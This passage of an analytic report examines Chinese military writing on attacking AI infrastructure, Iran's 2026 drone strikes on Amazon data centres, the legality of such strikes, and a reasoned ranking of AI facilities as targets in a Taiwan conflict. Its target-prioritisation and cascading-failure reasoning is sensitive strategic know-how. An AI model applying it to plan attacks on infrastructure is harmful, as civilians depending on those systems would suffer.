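Losing the computing power used for inference, or running AI models, hurts a force at once, whereas the effects of losing training capacity come mainly later. But a force short of inference capacity could give urgent jobs priority or use smaller models that need less computing power, so a partial loss might slow it down without stopping it.

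Defense One describes two Chinese approaches to attacking computing power. "Hard-kill" attacks would hit data centres and their links with physical or cyber strikes. "Soft-kill" attacks would fill the battlefield with electromagnetic noise so that the enemy's computers waste capacity sorting through it. The noise could affect small computers in the field as well as large facilities at home.

In the PLA's older categories, a data centre is a node in an enemy's physical network, and the cables that serve it carry flows of information. Existing doctrine therefore already justifies striking one. But there is little evidence that PLA writers single out data centres. Defense One's account of the May 2025 article mentions them in half a sentence and does not specify whether they are military or commercial.

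There is better evidence that PLA engineers fear such attacks. Wang and colleagues cite two professors at the PLA Army Engineering University, Kang and Li, who worried in 2025 that adversaries might attack supporting infrastructure such as computing centres or power plants. Someone who sees a computing centre as a weak point at home would presumably see it as one abroad, but that is an inference, and the professors' concern about defence does not show that the PLA has chosen such targets.

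The effect of a strike on a data centre also depends on where the computing happens. The 2021 article in PLA Daily that compared decision times also praised edge computing, which processes data close to the sensor that collects it. If a missile recognises its target with an onboard chip, losing a distant data centre will not make it miss. Large facilities matter more for combining reports from many sensors, planning across a whole theatre and retraining models after the enemy changes its behaviour.

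The advice to hit data, algorithms and computing power all at once may be because each can partly make up for a shortage of another, so an enemy who lost only one might still be able to adapt. PLA researchers are themselves working on algorithms that perform well with little data, and a smaller model can keep running on fewer chips.

### What the PLA asks companies to build

Procurement documents show what PLA units want to buy, beyond what PLA writers discuss in newspaper articles. For *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They found the requests with keywords and a language model, then read a large subset themselves. They concentrated on command, communications, cyber operations,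 intelligence and targeting, and mostly left robots, autonomous vehicles, satellites and chips for later studies.

The requests the study describes are overwhelmingly for the PLA's own use of AI. They include systems to combine data from different sensors, detect submarines, track satellites, forecast political events and suggest decisions to commanders. One was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. The study does not count requests by task, because many were vague or covered several, so it gives no exact share for attacks on enemy AI.

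A smaller group of the requested tools would help the PLA disrupt an enemy's systems. It includes AI tools to detect and interfere with satellite communications, a library of jamming algorithms, and software that could be used in cyberattacks. These could damage an enemy's AI indirectly by cutting off its data. The PLA also requested systems for making deepfakes, which are realistic false images, video or sound, but these are meant to deceive people. Probasco and colleagues describe no request aimed at an enemy's models, training data or data centres.

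In several requests, the PLA sought tools to find backdoors, detect deepfakes, see through camouflage and counteract jamming. These tools would protect it against the kinds of attack its own writers propose.

The missing category could mean that counter-AI warfare is still mostly an idea, or that the PLA buys such tools in secret, since the dataset contains only public documents. Many of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests experiments, and the researchers do not know which of them led to working systems. It is safer to conclude that the PLA is trying to depend more on AI, whether or not it plans to attack other countries' AI. The PLA also depends partly on foreign hardware, as some requests sought chips from the American companies NVIDIA and AMD, a subject that CSET's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*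 (2026) covers.

Wang and colleagues similarly found many reports of PLA units using AI to manage supplies, but only conceptual discussion of using it to speed up combat decisions or coordinate groups of autonomous machines. In January 2026, however, Chinese state television reported that researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology had tested software that let one operator control more than 200 drones.

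### Can machines replace commanders?

An attack on AI achieves less if people can take over when the software fails. Chinese authors disagree about how far machines should replace people.

Most of the writers in the CNA survey expected humans to remain in charge. Some relied on Marxist and Maoist teaching that people decide wars. Others argued that machines lack the creativity to surprise an enemy, or that war is ultimately a struggle to influence other people. Li Xu, writing for the party journal *Qiushi* in 2019, thought giving machines total autonomy would be a disaster for humanity, and added that it takes human ingenuity to find the weak points in an enemy's intelligent weapons.

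A minority thought that war would become too fast and complex for this. Li Minghai argued in PLA Daily in 2019 that people would eventually support decisions made by machines, reversing their current roles. Li's evidence included the 2016 victory of Google's AlphaGo program over the Go champion Lee Sedol. Go is a weak comparison for war because both players see the whole board and neither can tamper with it.

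Most of the writers would leave the decision to start or stop fighting to people. They disagree more about how much control people should have over individual strikes. Some would have a human approve every strike, while others would let weapons find, attack and assess targets by themselves once a human had set the mission.

The same tension appears in two more recent works that Wang and colleagues cite. In 2025, two authors from an air defence brigade of the Eastern Theatre Command, which faces Taiwan, described software that would assign targets to weapons and complete the kill chain autonomously. Liu Kui, of the Nanjing Army Command College, argued in 2024 that AI models cannot take responsibility for what they do, so their users must understand the models' limits and make clear who is accountable.

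The PLA's official position is that a human commander has the final say in operations that use AI. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles for set phrases and found that the number stating this principle rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Articles about AI also increased, from 967 to 2,513, so the share stating the principle rose only from about 5 to 6 per cent. The newspaper has kept repeating the principle, but the counts don't show that it has become much more insistent. Lim also notes that they reflect the institution's public position, not what officers privately believe.

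Some outside analysts think the PLA will rely on AI anyway because it doubts its officers. PLA writers use the phrase "five incapables" for officers who struggle to judge a situation, understand their superiors' intent, make decisions, deploy forces or handle surprises. Probasco and colleagues write that the PLA sees AI decision aids as a way to make up for these weaknesses, and FPRI (2025), an American think tank, calls AI a substitute for the combat experience that Chinese forces lack. But Pollpeter and Kerrigan found no article in their sample that recommended AI as a remedy for the five incapables. Chinese thinking may have changed since 2020, or outsiders may be attributing a motive to the PLA that PLA writers seldom state.

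Lim connects this distrust to Xi's purges. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, the last two top PLA leaders with substantial operational experience. A shortage of experienced commanders could make Xi keener on AI and leave fewer people able to manage without it. The effect on a battle is less certain, because the officers who would take over from a failed targeting system work in brigade and theatre headquarters, well below the Central Military Commission.

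The example of a ship that stays within range for 20 minutes shows what is at stake. With human staff, each run through the kill chain took ten minutes and succeeded 66 per cent of the time. Suppose that AI halves the time and leaves the success rate unchanged, and that an attacker then disables the AI before the ship arrives. (The numbers are again only an illustration.)

| Situation | Attempts in 20 minutes | Success rate per attempt | Chance that at least one succeeds |
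|---|---|---|---|
| The AI works | 4 | 66% | 99% |
| The AI fails and practised staff take over | 2 | 66% | 88% |
| The AI fails and staff out of practice take over | 2 | 22% | 39% |
| The AI fails and nobody can take over | 0 | None | 0% |

The same attack lowers the defenders' figure by 11 percentage points in one case and to zero in another. If most Chinese writers are right that people will stay in command, an attack on AI will mainly slow an enemy down, but if the minority is right, it could paralyse the enemy, which is the aim of system destruction warfare. A corrupted system that nobody suspects could be worse than any case in the table, because the defenders might fire all four times at decoys and have fewer missiles left for the next ship.

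Training people to doubt AI is therefore a form of defence. Defense One reports that PLA Daily warned in April 2025 against commanders becoming dependent on technology, and recommended exercises that use deception to teach them when to overrule AI. The PLA has to assume that American and Taiwanese officers can learn this too. But officers on either side who check every recommendation would lose some of the speed that made the AI worth having.

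## How civilian infrastructure and commercial data centres came to be discussed as targets

Chinese writers discussed civilian infrastructure as a target well before they paid much attention to commercial data centres. The best-known discussion, from May 2025, was about Taiwan's gas, electricity and water. Interest in data centres grew in 2026, after Iran attacked several of Amazon's.

### A scheme to collapse Taiwan's cities

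In 2025, the Chinese magazine *Naval and Merchant Ships* published an article under the name Su Ming proposing "urban collapse warfare", in which the PLA would attack a few carefully chosen sites and let the damage spread. Liu's *Systems collapse could knock out Taiwan without a fight, military magazine says*, in the South China Morning Post, puts the number of "super critical" targets at 30 to 40, including liquefied natural gas (LNG) facilities. Asia Times lists the others as power, water and communications facilities. It mentions "data hubs" in its introduction, but not in its list of critical sites. According to the magazine article, the attacks would cause days without electricity or water, stalled traffic, disrupted phone and internet service, delayed medical care and food shortages, which would destroy the will to resist.

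This applies system destruction warfare to a whole society, and it relies on the doctrine's most doubtful assumption, that an enemy who loses the ability to function will also lose the will to fight.

The article's model of spreading failures starts from the fact that infrastructure systems depend on one another. Gas fuels power stations, power stations run water pumps and phone masts, and repair crews need phones and clear roads. The damage can grow out of proportion to the attack. Suppose, using illustrative numbers that are not from the article, that three power lines supply a city and each can carry 100 units. On a quiet night each carries 60, so if an attacker cuts one, the other two carry 90 each and the lights stay on. On a hot evening each carries 80, so if one is cut, the other two would have to carry 120 each. Safety equipment then disconnects them, and the whole city loses power.

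The same attack does very different amounts of harm on the two evenings, which is why the article puts so much emphasis on timing. Christopher Sharman, who directs the US Naval War College institute that translated it, highlights three of the times it suggests: a major holiday, an election and the days before a typhoon. Presumably these are times when demand is unusual, repair crews are short-handed or a storm is about to cause more damage.

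In this scheme, AI would find the weak points in advance and adjust the attack as Taiwan's systems responded. Adjusting the attack is much harder, because the attacker would need live data on the load on Taiwan's networks and on the repairs under way.

The article carries little authority. The magazine belongs to the China State Shipbuilding Corporation, and magazines owned by state firms are among the least authoritative sources on PLA thinking. The introduction in the Naval War College's translation, *How to Leverage the 'Butterfly Effect' to Cause the Collapse* (Su, 2026), also explains that an AI agent generated the analysis. The agent can run on ordinary language models such as DeepSeek's, and its developers gave it ideas from Strait Thunder-2025A, a PLA exercise aimed at Taiwan. In under seven minutes, it generated more than 16,000 Chinese characters and the concept of urban collapse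 warfare. The introduction warns that the content is based on public information from the internet and may differ from actual circumstances.

The list of targets may therefore contain little beyond what a careful reader could have compiled from public websites. Sharman presents the article as a look at how Chinese analysts use systems theory and AI. That is partly fair, since people chose the exercise, built the software and decided to publish the result. But the article is better read as a demonstration of a writing tool than as a leak from a planning staff.

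In March 2025, two months before the magazine article, the more authoritative *Military Art*, a restricted journal that the Central Military Commission oversees, described "all-domain megacity incapacitation warfare", a concept for forcing Taipei into a quick surrender. RAND's *Total War on Taipei* calls it a rare example of how Chinese research shapes plans for a war over Taiwan, but stresses that it is not yet doctrine. The concept targets the population's will, as the magazine article does, but treats infrastructure differently. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), its planners avoid destroying power plants and other critical infrastructure, apparently because they are already thinking about reconstruction.

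A government that intends to rule Taiwan afterwards has good reason to prefer damage that it can undo. The same reasoning would protect data centres on the island from missiles more than from hacking or power cuts, and would not protect data centres in other countries at all. (This is an inference; neither text is known to discuss it.)

### Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, rents computers and storage to other organisations. It groups its data centres into regions and splits each region into "availability zones", separate sites that can take over from one another. The region in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) has three zones.

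The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American bases. Before sunrise on 1 March, Iranian Shahed drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the UAE, and a third in Bahrain was damaged the same morning. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, calls this the first physical attack on public cloud infrastructure. AWS reported structural damage and power loss, according to *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (Chan, 2026). Water used to put out the fires caused further damage.

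Two of the three zones in the UAE stopped working properly. Amazon Web Services explained in a status report that the third kept running, but some of its services suffered because they relied on the other two. Customers in both countries had trouble with rented computers, file storage and databases. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that standard recovery plans assume a local accident, such as a fire or power cut, and that they failed because two zones were lost at once.

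People in the UAE quickly noticed when banking, payment, ride-hailing and food delivery apps failed, along with business software. The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026) also lists government bodies among the affected customers.

AWS was slow to grasp how bad the damage was. *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai* (404 Media) reports that AWS first expected to restore connections in several hours, then said recovery would take at least a day and advised customers to move to other regions, ideally in Europe. On 15 September, more than six months later, it announced that some data was permanently lost. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) reports that AWS cannot recover anything that customers kept only in one of the UAE zones, or only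 in the Bahrain region. AWS promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

Most customers had moved by then. They restored backups in other regions or copied data they could still reach, according to the AWS statement in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). The strikes therefore only partly support the idea that an attacker can paralyse an enemy by hitting nodes. The data centres stayed broken for longer than most campaigns would last, but much of their work resumed elsewhere. A military without a second site would have fared worse, and even one with a second site might have lost the use of its software during the most critical hours.

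### Did Iran hit the Bahrain site directly?

The accounts conflict partly because Amazon's operations in Bahrain were disrupted on several different dates.

Iran probably did not hit the data centre itself on 1 March. AWS wrote that a drone struck close to it, and RUSI attributes the damage to debris. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) counts it among three data centres that drones or missiles "struck", but this looks like a loose summary, as AWS's description is more specific and comes from a source closer to the event. Just Security's legal analysis, *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, adds that it is unclear whether the drone narrowly missed the data centre or had another target.

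On 23 March Amazon said that drone activity had disrupted its Bahrain cloud region again. The Nation's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*, which draws on Reuters, could not confirm a direct hit.

The case for a direct hit is strongest for 1 April. The day before, Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) had threatened to attack American technology companies in the region. Bahrain's interior ministry then reported a fire at a company's facility after an Iranian attack, without naming the company. *Amazon's Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* (Pattanaik, 2026) cites a source who told the Financial Times that the strike had damaged Amazon's cloud operations. MEA Tech Watch's *Iran strikes Batelco headquarters in Bahrain* places the fire at a site in Hamala that belonged to Batelco, a telecommunications company, and housed AWS equipment.

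In July the IRGC claimed that its cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain (TechSpot, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, 2026). Only Iran has made this claim, and such a strike would have made little difference to customers because, according to Markovic, the Bahrain region had already been completely lost in April.

### Why a commercial data centre can be a military node

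A commercial data centre becomes part of a kill chain when armed forces run their software in it. The main American example is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the US military uses to combine intelligence and choose targets. Maven runs on AWS, according to RUSI. A drone might send video to a rented computer, where software marks possible targets, and officers in a headquarters then decide which to strike. The data centre that houses the computer is as much a part of that chain as the drone and the headquarters, whoever owns it.

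Militaries use commercial clouds for more than Maven. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the US military also uses AWS to run the unclassified version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share a Pentagon cloud contract worth $9 billion. Ukraine keeps its Delta battlefield management system in a public cloud. Israel's military reportedly stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft computers in the Netherlands until the company cut off the unit responsible in 2025.

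The IRGC used this argument, saying that its strikes were aimed at data centres that support "the enemy's" military and intelligence operations (News On AIR, *Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain*, 2026). But nobody has shown that the sites Iran hit did such work, and the US military has not disclosed whether the strikes affected its operations. The Pentagon generally requires cloud contractors to store its data in the United States, unless the data sits on military premises or an official approves an exception. Just Security therefore thinks that any military use of the Gulf sites would more likely have been for running AI, which benefits from computers close to the fighting, than for storing data.

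RUSI considers it very unlikely that Iran knew whether American or Israeli forces used these buildings, and suggests other motives. The strikes hurt the Gulf states' reputation as a safe place for investment, put pressure on large American companies and made ordinary people feel the effects of the war. Iran could also have wanted to damage military computing, but these other motives explain why it might consider the strikes worthwhile even if they made no difference to the fighting.

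Cloud computing makes it harder to find the right node to attack. Providers do not publish who their customers are or where each customer's work runs, and they can move that work between buildings. Other units depend on the software and its data, not on the building that houses them. Unlike a radar station, a data centre can therefore lose its military importance overnight without any change that a satellite could photograph. An attacker would need access to the provider's or the military's networks to know, and an intruder with that access might prefer to disable the software quietly rather than strike the building.

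### The legal test for attacking one

International law allows an attack on a building only if it is a "military objective". The building must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or disabling it must bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. This definition comes from Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that Iran, Israel and the United States never joined. Just Security treats the definition as customary law, which binds states whether or not they joined the treaty.

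Whether a data centre is a lawful target depends mostly on what it does now or will do later. It contributes to military action if it stores military intelligence, supports operational planning or runs military AI, but not if it only keeps personnel records for the US Army Corps of Engineers' civilian park rangers. A contract between Amazon and the Pentagon does not make every Amazon building a target. Past work does not count, so having trained a military model before the war would not justify an attack on a data centre. If engineers there were retraining that model during the war, the data centre could be a lawful target.

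The attacker has to establish all this beforehand. Under the prevailing view, an attacker who is in doubt must treat the building as civilian. Iranian state television said that the strikes aimed "to identify the role" of the data centres, but the law does not allow an attack for that purpose.

Even when a target is lawful, the attacker must take feasible precautions to spare civilians, and must call off an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. If military data is backed up elsewhere, destroying one copy may still bring a definite advantage, but a small one, so it justifies less civilian harm.

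States disagree about how to apply these limits when soldiers and civilians share a data centre. The United States and Israel hold that the whole building becomes a military objective, so an attacker need not weigh damage to the civilian servers inside it. The International Committee of the Red Cross and others hold that the attacker must weigh that damage. On their view, an attacker who could cut off military users by hacking, or hit only one part of the building, might have to do that instead of destroying the whole building.

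Foreseeable harm outside the building counts on both views if it involves death, injury or physical damage, for example when patients are injured because their hospital loses a service they depend on. Trouble reaching a bank account does not count unless it leads to something like severe hunger. Lawyers have not settled whether to count a system that stops working without physical damage, or whether the law protects data as an object. Outsiders do not know who most of a cloud provider's customers are, so an attacker may be unable to predict the harm with confidence.

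Just Security concludes that the strikes on the Amazon data centres were unlawful if the centres had no current or planned military use. If they did have a military use, too little information is public to judge whether the strikes were lawful.

Urban collapse warfare would have trouble meeting the same test. It would cut off water and power to make people in Taiwan give up. Legally, a military advantage must hinder the enemy's operations or help one's own, and breaking civilian morale does not count. A Chinese lawyer would have to show what each gas terminal or pumping station did for Taiwan's armed forces. That would be easier for a terminal whose fuel powers military bases than for a city's waterworks.

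Defending states must also do what is practicable to protect civilians from the effects of attack, which could mean keeping military software out of data centres that serve banks and hospitals. South Korea runs a separate data centre for sensitive defence documents, and Amazon has built self-contained portable data centres for the Pentagon. Relying on shared facilities gives a government more capacity, but it also gives an enemy a better legal argument for striking them.

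### What Chinese writers made of the war

Chinese military writers followed the Iran war closely, and much of what they wrote was about AI in general. According to Liu's *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military*, a PLA Daily commentary called it the first war in which AI had contributed to the whole cycle of operations, from analysing intelligence to assessing results. Tye Graham, a retired US Army officer, surveyed this literature in *What China's PLA says it is learning from the Iran war*, published by Breaking Defense in August 2026. Theorists at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology studied Maven and described AI being used throughout the kill web, including to combine intelligence, rank targets and plan routes. Kuang Lasheng, of the Academy of Military Sciences, was more cautious, crediting much of the American success to years of intelligence work before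 the war and arguing that powerful algorithms produce little of value from old or unreliable information.

If AI contributes to every stage of the kill web, the computers that run it become more attractive targets. Two texts in Graham's survey draw this conclusion. On 12 April 2026, Zhao Lei and Liu Ning of the PLA's National Defense University wrote in *Guangming Daily*, a national newspaper controlled by the Communist Party, that modern war increasingly links the kill chain to the supply chain. They listed airfields, ports, warehouses, pipelines, power infrastructure and data centres as targets whose loss could weaken the wider combat system.

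The second text was a May 2026 report on "infrastructure warfare" from a think tank affiliated with the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. The term referred to attacks on energy, transport, financial and digital infrastructure, and the report focused particularly on commercial clouds and data centres. According to the report, the more AI helps to collect intelligence, identify targets and guide precision strikes, the more the infrastructure behind it becomes a physical target.

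These two texts go further than the PLA's older books, which did not discuss attacks on commercial data centres. Zhao and Liu list data centres alongside airfields. The think tank's report gives a reason that would apply to American companies in a war over Taiwan. According to Graham, however, neither text names companies or sites for China to attack.

These publications have moderate authority. Zhao and Liu's university gives their views more weight than those in a shipbuilder's magazine, but they were writing a signed newspaper article. The think tank's link to an intelligence ministry may give its analysts good information, but the ministry does not choose targets for the PLA. Graham concludes that none of the publications proves that the PLA has turned the lessons of Iran into doctrine, force structure or purchases.

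It is also unclear whether either text recommends such attacks. Both describe a war in which Iran attacked American data centres and the United States and Israel attacked Iranian infrastructure. A Chinese reader could take either text as advice on what to hit or as a warning about what China needs to protect. The second reading is quite plausible for the think tank's report, because the ministry's work includes counter-intelligence and domestic security. Other Chinese writers on the war drew defensive lessons, for instance about backup command posts. The two readings are compatible, however, because an analysis of why data centres are weak points applies to both sides. A PLA planner could use a warning about Chinese facilities as a guide to American ones.

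Some of the Chinese discussion comes from foreign sources. *CISS 海外信息专报* (2026), a digest of foreign articles published by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, repeats in an April 2026 issue the claim that AI infrastructure has turned from a commercial asset into a strategic target. Hamid Dahouei and Arash Reisinezhad made the claim in the American magazine *Foreign Policy*. They also argued that a country with little computing power of its own can use cheap drones to deprive others of theirs, and that Gulf rules on storing data domestically had packed data centres too closely together. Anyone who searches Chinese texts for such phrases could easily mistake an argument from an American magazine for evidence of Chinese intentions.

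The same issue summarises a proposal by Katherine Carroll, a US Space Force major and researcher at Georgetown University. Carroll expects wartime demand for chips to retrain military AI to exceed what the Pentagon's isolated, classified data centres can supply. Under the proposal, the Pentagon would prepare to move classified work into commercial data centres in an emergency, using software to keep it apart from other customers' work, instead of stockpiling chips. Carroll's argument appeared on 7 April, and a summary was available to Chinese readers later that month. If the United States adopted the idea, Chinese analysts would have a stronger case for treating its commercial data centres as military nodes, and they would not need a theory of their own to make it.

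The evidence is better for gas terminals than for data centres. During Strait Thunder-2025A the PLA attacked a mock LNG plant and released the footage, and Asia Times describes the exercise as a simulated attack on Taiwan's largest LNG depot. An exercise takes more effort than an article and involves the units that would fight, although releasing the footage also served to frighten Taiwan. None of the writers on the Iran war reports a PLA drill against a mock data centre.

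## Which AI facilities the doctrine would put first in a war over Taiwan

No published Chinese text ranks AI facilities as targets, so any ranking is an inference from the PLA's method of choosing nodes, not a Chinese plan. Under that method, the first targets in a short war over Taiwan would be the servers that headquarters use to fight, and the last would be the enormous clusters that train new models.

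### Four questions about a facility

A planner following the doctrine would first ask whether a facility would help the enemy fight before the war is likely to end. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), the PLA is instructed to avoid war where possible and otherwise to keep it short, with few losses. But the department also thinks the PLA might blockade Taiwan for weeks or months, so a planner could not rely on a single estimate of the war's length.

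How hard the facility is to replace also matters. The replacement might be another data centre, a stock of spare chips, or a staff officer with a map and a telephone.

Whether China can reach the facility depends on how it attacks. The department expects Chinese strikes to be effective up to 1,500–2,000 nautical miles (about 2,800–3,700 km) from the mainland, a range that covers Taiwan, Japan and Guam. Hackers can reach much further, but only into networks they have already entered. Jamming can cut a distant data centre off from its users without damaging the building.

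The last consideration is what an attack would provoke. PLA writing on "war control" covers how to manage a war's start, scale, escalation and end, and a strike that brings in a new enemy works against that aim. This does not rule such strikes out, and the department reads recent PLA texts as showing more comfort with conventional escalation, including precision strikes far outside the combat zone.

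A facility that contributes nothing before the war ends is a poor target however easy it is to reach, so the answers cannot simply be added up. Beijing might accept the provocation of a strike if the military gain were large enough.

### Servers in a deployed headquarters

A headquarters that has moved into the theatre might be at an air base on Okinawa, aboard a ship or in a bunker on Taiwan. Some of its AI may run on on-site servers so it keeps working when outside links fail. If those servers stop, the staff immediately lose the software that combines sensor reports and proposes targets.

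The harm this does depends on whether the staff have practised working without the software, as in the earlier example of the ship. A second headquarters with its own servers would also reduce it.

Most such headquarters would be within missile range, but mobile ones are hard to find. The department also expects the PLA to struggle to assess damage quickly enough to decide whether to strike again. Once American and Chinese forces are fighting, though, attacking a military headquarters would do little to escalate the war further.

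These servers therefore come first, although AI is only part of the reason. The PLA would want to attack the headquarters for its commanders and communications even if the headquarters had no AI. *From Coercion to Invasion*, a study by Thorne and Haver for the security company Recorded Future, reports that a 2006 PLA textbook lists the enemy's centres for processing information and making decisions among the targets for a landing campaign. A server room in a headquarters fits that description almost exactly.

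### A US inference site serving military users

Suppose a data centre in Virginia runs models for several headquarters in the Pacific. It resembles the control centre that directed ten launchers in the earlier example, because one failure would affect all its users at once. The effect would be immediate, as it would be if the failure were in a deployed headquarters.

Replacing lost computing capacity could be easy or hard, depending on how secret the work is. A cloud company can move ordinary work to another region, as most of Amazon's customers in the Gulf did. Classified work can run only in data centres that the government has approved for it, and there are fewer of those. An attacker would need to know how much spare capacity these centres have, which is not public.

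A missile strike on Virginia would be an attack on the American homeland, and would risk retaliation far out of proportion to the few days of lost software it would cause. Hacking would be less provocative. The department already expects China to launch cyberattacks on American infrastructure in such a war, so hacking a data centre as well might not change Washington's response much.

The PLA may find it easier to cut users off from this site than to attack the site itself. The users are thousands of kilometres away and depend on satellite links and cables. If the PLA jams the link at a headquarters on Okinawa, that headquarters loses access to the models in Virginia, even though the data centre is still running. This also fits the doctrine's preference for attacking flows of information. However, the PLA would have to repeat the attack for each headquarters, whereas disabling the data centre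 would affect all of them.

The site comes second as a target for hacking and for attacks on its links, but it would be much lower as a target for missiles.

### A regional cloud site in an allied country

A commercial cloud site in Japan could run military software closer to the fighting than one in Virginia, with less delay and fewer network links that could be cut. It might instead serve only banks and games companies, and an outsider would find it hard to tell which, as with the Amazon sites in the Gulf.

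Many of China's missiles can reach Japan, so the main obstacle to striking data centres there is political. In November 2025 Japan's prime minister, Takaichi, called a Chinese invasion of Taiwan a potential "survival-threatening situation" for Japan. That phrase can serve as a legal justification for Japanese military action, according to the U.S. Intelligence Community's annual threat assessment (2026). If Japan were still undecided, a missile strike on a data centre near Tokyo might bring it into the war. The Department of Defense interprets one of the three capabilities that the PLA is trying to build by 2027 as the ability to keep other states out of a war.

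The order could change if Japan is already fighting, or if China has already struck American bases there. Attacking the regional site would then add less provocation. If that site is known to run military AI, it could move above the one in Virginia, because missiles could destroy the regional site. If its military use is not known, it ranks third.

Malaysia is not an American ally, but its state of Johor, next to Singapore, has attracted many American and Chinese data centres. In an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College find it hard to imagine China attacking Malaysia. They think Beijing would more likely press the Malaysian government to deny American firms access, or try to limit the flow of data to Singapore, which supports US military logistics. This seems right, because China would gain little from bombing a district where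 its own companies have data centres if a diplomatic threat could achieve the same result.

Vogt and Kollars also suggest that new data centres in southern Taiwan, away from the usual invasion routes around Taipei, could give China something to seize and preserve. These data centres look more valuable as a prize after the war than as nodes during it, because they would probably lose power and their links abroad well before Chinese soldiers arrived.

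### A US cluster training a frontier model

Companies train frontier models, the most capable of their time, at some of the largest computing sites ever built. Vogt and Kollars list plans for an 11-gigawatt site in Texas and a 7.2-gigawatt one in Montana. They argue that such campuses concentrate great economic and military value in a few fixed places. A planner who ranked targets by cost or number of chips would put these campuses first.

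The doctrine would not put training clusters first, because a target's value depends on what stops working when it fails. Destroying a training cluster leaves existing models intact, so headquarters could keep using them. The cluster would be very hard to replace, especially if the war had also interrupted supplies from Taiwan's chip factories, but this matters only if the enemy needs the cluster before the war ends. An attack on one of the most expensive industrial sites in the United States would also be highly provocative.

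The distinction between training and inference is not always clear in practice. Many of the chips that train models can also run them, so a company could turn a training cluster over to military users in an emergency. A planner trying to cut off inference might have to treat the training cluster as a backup, like the second control centre in the earlier example.

| Facility | Does it help in a 30-day war? | Is it hard to replace? | Can China reach it? | What would an attack provoke? |
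|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Servers in a deployed headquarters | Yes, at once | Depends on backups and staff | Yes, if the PLA can find it | Little beyond the existing war |
| 2. US inference site serving military users | Yes, at once | Harder for classified work | By hacking or cutting links; missiles are a remote option | Moderate for hacking, extreme for missiles |
| 3. Regional cloud site in an allied country | Only if it runs military software | Usually not | Yes, in Japan | Could bring in the host country |
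| 4. US cluster training a frontier model | Hardly at all | Yes | As for the US inference site | Severe, for little military gain |

### Why timing matters

The training cluster comes last because the models it trains could arrive too late to affect the war. Suppose a war lasts 30 days and the United States needs 90 days to train a new model and put it into military use. If China destroys the cluster on the first day, the United States loses a model that would have arrived two months after the war ended.

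Suppose China instead disables the inference capacity that American headquarters rely on, and restoring it takes five days. The headquarters would have no AI for those five days, which might be when the invasion fleet is crossing the strait.

Comparing the two attacks in other wars requires one more assumption, since a new model improves on an old one and does not replace having nothing. Say that the new model would make military AI 20 per cent more useful. Five days without the new model then cost as much as one day without any AI. To do more harm than the five-day outage, the loss of the cluster must deprive the United States of the new model for more than 25 days of the war:

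5 ÷ 0.2 = 25

With a 90-day development time, the war would have to last more than 115 days. The table applies the same assumptions to four situations.

| Situation | Length of war | New model would be ready after | Days of use lost | Equivalent days without any AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training starts with the war | 30 days | 90 days | 0 | 0 |
| Training began 70 days before the war | 30 days | 20 days | 10 | 2 |
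| Development takes only ten days | 30 days | 10 days | 20 | 4 |
| Long war | 180 days | 90 days | 90 | 18 |

Losing the cluster does more harm than the five-day outage only in the long war. Even then, the calculation assumes that nobody else can finish training the model. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, and another cluster could resume from the latest copy. If that delayed the new model by 20 days, the loss would fall from 18 equivalent days to four.

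The arithmetic also weights every day equally, which makes the training cluster look like a better target than it is. The doctrine emphasizes the critical phase of a campaign, which would probably come early in an invasion of Taiwan.

### Where the ranking could fail

The ranking depends most on the war being short. China's leaders want a short war, but they have seen Russia plan for a quick victory in Ukraine and fail to get one. The Department of Defense thinks the PLA has learned from Ukraine about the danger of a long conflict. It also reports that PLA writers discuss "national total war", in which a war with the United States would draw on all of each country's resources.

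In a long war, training clusters would move up the target list, along with chip factories and the plants that make electrical equipment, because the attacker would have time to strike more than once and the war would last long enough for the defender to need what it had lost. Beijing could hardly know on the first day whether the war would be long. It might therefore spare training clusters at first and reconsider if the fighting dragged on, which would also postpone the provocation of striking them.

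Faster AI development weakens the ranking in another way. In a 30-day war, a new model that made military AI 20 per cent more useful would have to be ready within five days to matter more than the outage. A model that made it twice as useful would matter as much as the outage after five days of use, so it could be ready as late as day 25. AI systems that speed up AI research could both shorten development and make the new model a bigger improvement.

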